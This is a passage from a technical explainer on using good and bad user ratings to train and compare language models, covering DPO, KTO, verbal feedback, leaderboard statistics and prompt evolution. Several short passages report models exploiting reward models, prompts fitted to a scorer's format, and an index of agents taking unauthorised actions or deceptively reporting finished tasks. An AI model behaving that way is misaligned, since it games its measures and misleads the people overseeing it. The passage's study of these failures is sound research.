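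| Penalties for C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |

Each penalty on C still favours A over B, even when C has almost no probability left to lose, so B's probability falls almost to zero although nobody rated it. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect and used it to explain why running DPO for too long makes even preferred replies less likely.

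Updating a language model on one example changes its predictions for others, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Penalising one summary therefore also lowers the probability of text that the model processes similarly. In the library's log, a downvoted summary may share most of its wording with an upvoted one, so penalising the first can make both less likely.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that, on a small model, DPO lowered the log-likelihood of preferred replies by 11.90 and of rejected ones by 26.35, while the log-likelihood of the model's top choice rose by 5.85. Training appeared to succeed because the gap between preferred and rejected replies widened by 14.45. But a fall of 11.90 makes a reply about 150,000 times less likely. For a long reply, the change per word is smaller than that figure suggests, but it is still in the wrong direction.

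In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred replies. It can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" became much more likely.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training on a pair changes the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's list. Suppose each list has just one number, for how strongly the word denies something, and it is 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the direction is 2 − 3, or −1, which means denying less. The logits then change in proportion to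 −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. Real models use thousands of numbers for each word, and training also changes the lists, but the more two replies have in common, the more the shared part cancels out.

Razin and colleagues found the same problem when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and a judge marked refusals as better than other replies. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. This happened even though the models were trained on their own replies.

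Adding a loss for imitating the preferred replies prevented the fall, and training only on the 5% of pairs with the most distinct replies raised refusal rates further. The team measured distinctness from the model's internal representations because the number of differences in wording did not predict displacement. They also point out that displacement is often harmless, since the probability may move to other good replies.

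They did not test KTO, and its single ratings don't produce the same direct subtraction. KTO's push on a bad reply also fades, which limits how far training pushes the reply down. But the fading depends on how much the reply's probability has changed since training began, not on how low it already was. If an old model wrote a bad reply that the current model would almost never produce, the reply's log-ratio still starts at 0, so KTO pushes it down at close to full strength. A developer with an old log should therefore consider removing downvoted replies that the current model finds extremely unlikely.

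Other proposed fixes reduce the penalty gradually. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens it for rejected replies that are already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images, traces the instability to oversized updates from "easy negatives", bad replies that the model already avoids. Fresh samples don't remove the risk entirely, because a policy sometimes generates an unlikely word and gets a penalty for it. *SPS* (2026) describes squeezing in that setting too.

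Discarding the thumbs-down would avoid these problems but might lose something useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated DPO's updates into those from preferred replies and those from rejected ones. The rejected replies had no clear effect on how the model handled examples like its training data, but later in training they affected how it handled unfamiliar ones. They may help explain why DPO generalises better than imitation.

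### Learning from bad replies alone

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, developed a method at Google DeepMind that can use either kind of rating alone. They define the goal as the reference model with its bad outputs removed:

$$q(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big(1 - P(\text{bad} \mid y)\big)$$

If C is always bad and A and B are always good, this gives A a probability of 0.67, B 0.33 and C 0. The two good answers keep their original ratio of 2 to 1, unlike in the earlier table, where A got nearly all the probability.

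In simplified notation, training maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\log \pi_\theta(y)] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log \pi_\theta(y)] - k\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two kinds of feedback. Each average covers only its own class, so setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives the library's 9,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down equal total weight. The last term is an anchor that penalises the policy for dropping replies that the reference model would write, and $k$ sets its strength.

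The anchor keeps training stable when all the feedback is negative. In the three-answer example, with $\alpha$ at 0 and $k$ at 2, repeated penalties for C leave A at about 0.80 and B at 0.20, however long training continues. The ideal values are 0.67 and 0.33, but B's probability does not fall to zero. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that $k$ had to be larger than $1-\alpha$ for learning from bad outputs alone to be stable. Learning from good outputs alone worked with or without the anchor.

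They tested stored data on a robot that stacks objects, using 140,000 recorded attempts. A separate model labelled the actions in the first 40,000 attempts as good or bad, and the policy could also imitate all the recordings:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating everything | 24 |
| Good actions only | 27 |
| Imitating everything and learning from good actions | 26 |
| Imitating everything and avoiding bad actions | 77 |
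| All three | 93 |

The team chose data with many bad attempts and few good ones so that negative feedback would be useful. The library's log has the opposite mix, so its thumbs-down ratings will probably help less.

In the language experiment, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on fresh replies. Of every four replies, the two that a reward model scored highest counted as good and the other two as bad. The model could learn from good replies alone, bad replies alone or both, and it learned fastest from both. Training on both also led it to start exploiting the reward model soonest, after which GPT-4's ratings of its replies fell. The experiment shows that a model can learn from bad replies alone, but not that this works on a stored log of user ratings.

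KTO has no such anchor. Its reference point uses the same measure of distance from the reference model, but training treats that point as fixed and doesn't try to reduce it. Hugging Face notes that some people have trained successfully with KTO on rejected replies alone, and for this it advises a conservative learning rate, which means smaller steps.

The library could also avoid penalizing old replies directly by training a reward model on the log and using it to score new replies, much as Meta did with heart reactions. Penalties would then apply only to replies that the policy still writes. But the policy could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as Meta's policy did with its goodbyes.

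### Training on the words of the feedback

Some logs contain written complaints as well as thumbs. A comment such as "Lovely to read, but the children's room was shut on Saturday" contains both praise and a correction, and a single positive or negative number loses one of them. Tayal and colleagues describe training methods that range from keeping whole critiques to reducing each judgement to a single number.

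Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep the words. Their model learns to write a reply given both the prompt and the feedback that the reply received. A bad summary becomes an example of what to write when the expected feedback is "gives the wrong opening days". Training makes every reply in the log more likely, but only when the model also sees that reply's feedback, so there is no downward push and no negative weight to choose. When someone uses the model, the developer adds positive feedback such as "accurate and clear" to the prompt. Ideally, the model then writes replies with probability

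$$\pi(y \mid x, c^{+}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(c^{+} \mid x, y)$$

where $c^{+}$ is the positive feedback. Suppose the original model writes the plain summary 30% of the time and the fluent one 70%, and readers call 80% of the plain ones and 20% of the fluent ones accurate and clear. Asking for that feedback raises the plain summary's share to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%.

The team tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, using feedback from GPT-5-nano. Training on stored answers raised average accuracy on five maths tests from 27.0% to 28.8%, while imitating only the correct ones raised it to 30.4%. In a second stage, the model repeatedly wrote new answers with positive feedback in the prompt, received feedback on them and trained on the results. This raised accuracy to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from group relative policy optimization. Most of the gain therefore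 came from new answers, which a stored log can't provide.

The model learned what the feedback meant. On one maths test, it scored 68.5% when the prompt contained fully positive feedback and 17.1% when it contained fully negative feedback, so learning from bad answers had not stopped it from giving good ones. But asking for concise answers caused a problem in the second stage, because short answers received praise for being concise and training then made them even shorter.

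Feedback in the style of ordinary users also helped less than feedback in a professional reviewer's style, with an average accuracy of 32.8% compared with 35.3%. GPT-5-nano generated both kinds of feedback, and it is probably more consistent than real users are. The researchers also used known answers to select one right and one wrong reply to each problem for the first stage, but a log of summaries has no known answers to check against.

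A thumbs-down alone provides very little information for this method. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a simpler version that adds only a good or bad marker to each training example, and it did not outperform DPO at any model size. The library would therefore get more from this method if it asked readers who vote down a summary to write a few words about what was wrong.

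## How should good and bad ratings count when choosing between models?

Suppose the library has two versions of its summariser, C and D, and uses readers' ratings only to decide which one to keep, without retraining either.

### Four scores

Versions C and D have each written 1,000 summaries of similar notices. Readers gave C 80 good ratings and 20 bad ones, and gave D 50 good ratings and 5 bad ones. With $g$ good and $b$ bad ratings among $n$ summaries, the simplest score is the approval share, $g/(g+b)$. Another is $(g - kb)/n$, where $k$ is the number of good ratings that make up for one bad one.

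Both scores can mislead when versions have different numbers of ratings. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, points out that approval share ranks an item with 2 good ratings and no bad ones above an item with 100 good and 1 bad. Subtracting raw counts ranks an item with 5,500 good and 4,500 bad ratings above one with 600 good and 400 bad, although people like the second more. Dividing by the number of replies avoids that mistake. For approval share, Miller recommends a cautious estimate, the lower end of the Wilson interval:

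$$L = \frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2m} - z\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4m}\right)}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of ratings, $\hat p$ is the approval share, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The item with 2 good ratings scores 34%, and the one with 100 good ratings and 1 bad rating scores 95%.

| Score | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Approval share | 80% | 91% |
| Cautious estimate of approval | 71% | 80% |
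| Good minus bad, per 1,000 replies | 60 | 45 |
| Good minus 2 × bad | 40 | 40 |
| Good minus 3 × bad | 20 | 35 |

C scores higher with equal weighting, and D scores higher with any $k$ above 2. Choosing D over C loses 30 good ratings and avoids 15 bad ones, so the library has to decide whether one bad summary outweighs two good ones.

The fourth score needs different data. Readers see both versions' summaries of the same notice and vote for the better one. Each version then gets a rating $R$, which is a Bradley-Terry score on a larger scale:

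$$P(\text{D beats C}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_D - R_C)/400}}$$

If 60% of readers prefer D, its rating is 70 points higher. Neither version can benefit from easier notices or friendlier readers, because every voter judges both on the same notice. But $k$ can't be applied to these votes. A loss counts the same whether an awkward phrase or a wrong opening day caused it, and if both summaries are bad, one of them still wins.

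A larger $k$ also makes a score noisier, because it multiplies the chance variation in a small number of bad ratings. At $k = 3$, D leads by 15 points per 1,000 replies, but the standard error of that lead is about 19. The library would need roughly 6,000 replies from each version for a lead of that size to be statistically significant.

*Ranking Items With Star Ratings* gives a formula that builds this uncertainty into a weighted score. Each kind of rating is worth a chosen number of points, and the formula adds one imaginary rating of each kind. If the average is then $\bar s$ and the average of the squared points is $\overline{s^2}$, the score for $N$ real ratings of $K$ kinds is

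$$S = \bar s - z\sqrt{\frac{\overline{s^2} - \bar s^{\,2}}{N + K + 1}}$$

With 1 point for a good rating, 0 for no rating, −3 for a bad rating and $z = 1.65$, C scores −9 and D scores 16 per 1,000 replies. Cautious scores like these work well for deciding what to release but poorly for deciding what to test next, because a promising new version scores low until it has enough ratings.

### Unrated replies and serious mistakes

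Readers left 900 of C's summaries and 945 of D's unrated. Miller notes that people often don't bother to rate something mediocre, so silence also carries information. If an unrated reply is worth $u$ good ratings, the two versions tie when

$$k = 2 - 3u$$

If $u = 1/3$, C and D tie at $k = 1$, and D wins at any higher $k$. If silence usually means mild disappointment, $u$ is negative and C can win with $k$ above 2.

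It is better to check the unrated summaries than to guess how good they are. Suppose the library's staff read a random sample of them and find false statements in 2% of C's and 6% of D's. That adds about 18 bad summaries to C's 20 and 57 to D's 5, for totals of 38 and 62. If the remaining summaries are fine, C is the better version at every $k$.

A score can also mislead if it counts only what happens after a failure. Arena, a company that ranks models partly on what their users do, used to measure steerability by whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this gave models that made more mistakes more chances to pass and gave no credit to models that were right the first time. Since September 2026, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge.

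How serious the mistakes are could also reverse the choice. Perhaps all 20 of C's bad ratings are for awkward wording, while 3 of D's 5 are for wrong opening days. If awkward wording loses a model 1 point and a wrong day loses it 10, C scores 80 − 20 = 60 and D scores 50 − 2 − 30 = 18. With a single large $k$, D would have won because it had fewer complaints, even though it misled more families.

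### Minimum standards and old ratings

Even with separate penalties, a version can make up for dangerous errors with pleasant answers. With a penalty of 10, ten extra thumbs-up cancel one answer that gives the wrong opening day. The library could instead reject any version whose rate of severe failures is above a fixed limit, however popular it is, and then compare the remaining versions with a modest $k$.

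If staff check $n$ randomly chosen replies and find no severe failures, the true rate of severe failures could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Showing that a version fails severely less than once in 1,000 replies therefore takes about 3,000 checked replies without a severe failure.

Han and colleagues similarly recommend using Meta's heart predictor alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users, so developers could use it to spot a version that users would like less. Arena also now reports some failures separately. Its *Product Changelog* describes an index, launched in October 2026, of how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or deceptively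 report that they have finished a task.

Old ratings can be misleading if readers or notices have changed. A developer can reduce their influence by giving a rating of age $a$ the weight $2^{-a/h}$, where $h$ is the half-life. With a half-life of 30 days and steady traffic, the total weight equals about 44 days of ratings, so the score reflects recent conditions but is noisier. However, a model version with fixed parameters that gave a wrong opening day six months ago may do so again, so severe failures should stay on its record until someone shows that the cause is gone.

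Elo ratings, which come from chess, fade old results automatically. After each comparison, a rating changes by

$$R' = R + K(s - e)$$

where $s$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $e$ is the predicted chance of winning, and $K$ sets the step size. With $K = 32$, a version rated 1,000 gains about 24 points for beating one rated 1,200 and loses about 8 for losing to it. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note the cost of this approach: the running score never converges to a version's true strength, whereas a score fitted to all the votes at once does, provided that a fixed true strength exists.

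### How much data do rare ratings need?

Meta's test of hearts, with a base rate of about 0.1% and one million prompts per version, gives a good idea of the scale. The 9.7% lift from the smaller heart weight amounts to 1,097 hearts instead of about 1,000. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{N} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{N}}$$

which comes to 0.0046 percentage points. The difference was 0.0097 points, or 2.1 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.034. For the 28% rise from the larger weight, the p-value was about 4 in a billion.

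The p-value overstates the evidence for the smaller result, a 9.7% lift. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, but Meta had assigned users, not individual prompts, to each version, and one enthusiastic user may give many hearts. If these repeated ratings raised the variance by just 17%, the lift would no longer be statistically significant.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a relative change $r$ in a rating with base rate $p$, a developer needs roughly

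$$n \approx \frac{16}{p\,r^2}$$

replies from each version. For a 9.7% lift in hearts, that is about 1.7 million. If the library wanted to detect a drop of a quarter in a 2% rate of bad ratings, it would need about 13,000. Side-by-side votes take far fewer: if 60% of readers really prefer D, about 200 votes would probably reveal it. A small organisation should therefore ask some readers to compare versions instead of waiting for thumbs.

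### How public leaderboards use votes

The best-known leaderboard of this kind opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. Anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena reports more than 82 million votes. It originally used Elo ratings but now fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, giving extra weight to models with few comparisons.

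Small gaps in rating mean little in practice. In a sample ranking from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code for the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first with 1,124 points and an earlier preview of it was second with 1,098. That 26-point gap predicts that voters prefer the leader about 54% of the time.

Voters also like long, heavily formatted replies, so Arena estimates the effect of style along with each model's strength. In Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the model for length alone is

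$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_{\text{left}} - \beta_{\text{right}} + \gamma\,\frac{\ell_{\text{left}} - \ell_{\text{right}}}{\ell_{\text{left}} + \ell_{\text{right}}}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $\ell$ is the length of its reply and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. If $\gamma$ were 1.2, a model whose replies were always twice as long as its rival's could win 60% of votes and still get the same strength. The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. When Arena introduced the adjustment in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose.

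Reply lengths aren't assigned at random, so the adjustment can unfairly penalize a reply that is longer because it explains more. Arena has kept adding corrections. In May 2026, it adjusted for voters' preference for the reply on the left and for the advantage a model has when the earlier replies in a conversation came from the same company's models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time.

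### Can companies pick their best score?

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured large companies. The team, led by researchers at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, studied about two million votes. Companies could test variants of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. To show the effect of chance, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

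Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error and that any company may test several variants. It estimated that picking the best of 50 variants, with 3,000 votes, adds about 11 points, and that fresh votes remove this advantage. It also objected that the paper's simulated gains depended on an arbitrary choice of how much variants differ. The paper's figures are hard to reconcile because it reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

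The two sides disagree less about chance than they seem to. The identical copies had margins of error of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Arena's figure of 11 points fits a standard error of about 5, which more votes would produce.

The disagreement is harder to resolve when the variants really differ. Collecting fresh votes corrects for luck, but not for a company choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters. Arena sees that as finding a better model, while Singh and colleagues see it as overfitting. They found that raising the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a judge, not Arena's voters, to grade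 answers to a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the live rating would rise.

Arena first responded that it publishes only the released model's score, and the programmer Simon Willison complained that this missed the point about cherry-picking. Arena has since marked scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every variant's score and limit companies to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does neither. The library can avoid the problem of luck by retesting its winning version on new readers and reporting only the second score.

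### Evolving prompts with written feedback

In evolutionary prompt search, fitness means much what it does in biology. A program keeps a population of prompts for one fixed model, makes altered copies of the promising ones and drops the weak ones. The fitness of a prompt $\phi$ on an example $x$, in the notation of *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), is the average reward of the outputs it leads to:

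$$s(\phi; x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \phi)}[r(x, y)]$$

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds written feedback to this process. GEPA runs a prompt on a few examples, and an evaluator gives each output a score and an explanation, such as a list of the rubric items it failed. A language model then uses this feedback to rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same examples, GEPA adds it to the pool of candidate prompts and tests it on a larger set.

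For the library, the feedback might be "the summary lists every day, but the notice lists weekdays", and the rewritten prompt might tell the model to copy opening days exactly. The method uses the score to choose which prompts to keep and the written feedback to revise them, so a bad result is useful even without a large negative weight.

GEPA keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one example, unless another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks one of these prompts at random to build on, favouring those with the top score on more examples. This means later prompts can reuse what works in a prompt that handles only council minutes well. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this method raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, while always building on the prompt with the best average raised it to 54.9.

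Across six tasks, GEPA averaged 54.9, compared with 48.9 for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which changes the model's weights. GEPA used about 3,900 trial runs per task on average, while GRPO used 24,000. GRPO scored higher on a maths competition, by 38% to 32%. A program could check the answers for most of these tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about how the methods compare on summaries.

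Two related methods replace the numerical score with comparisons. *Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) has language models debate which of two outputs is better and uses the resulting Elo rating as the prompt's fitness. New prompts start at 1,000 and could not easily displace established ones, so the method reserves places for them. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) keeps only the current best text but saves the critique from every comparison, including those that the new text lost. Across four tasks, it averaged 62.4 to GEPA's 61.3 with Qwen3-8B, and 66.6 to GEPA's 67.0 with GPT-4.1 mini.

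Later tests suggest that evolving a prompt can fit it to the scoring method as well as to the task. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a maths test from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included an instruction to give only the final answer and specified the expected format, so some of the gain came from presenting answers in a form that the scorer accepted. Evolving a summariser's prompt could similarly fit it to a judge's preferences.

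Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, found a similar problem with an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. GEPA's prompt raised the agent's success rate from 62.5% to 70.8% on the original tasks. When the team added new tasks, the agent scored 54.5% with that prompt and 56.8% without it. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons about particular tasks. The percentages fit a test of only 44 attempts, which would mean the shortfall was a single attempt, but the loss of the earlier gain is harder to dismiss.

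Wang and colleagues' own method did best, scoring 72.7% on the expanded set before any further optimisation. During the search, it applies a minimum standard by rejecting any change that fixes new tasks but breaks ones the agent could already do. Wang and colleagues work for the company that makes the method, and nobody has shown that it would help as much with summaries.

*optimize_anything* (2026) extends GEPA's approach to any text and lets the search track several measures at once. If good and bad ratings were separate measures, the search could keep both C and D, because C has more good ratings and D has fewer bad ones. It could then combine C's appeal with D's caution before the library had to choose $k$.
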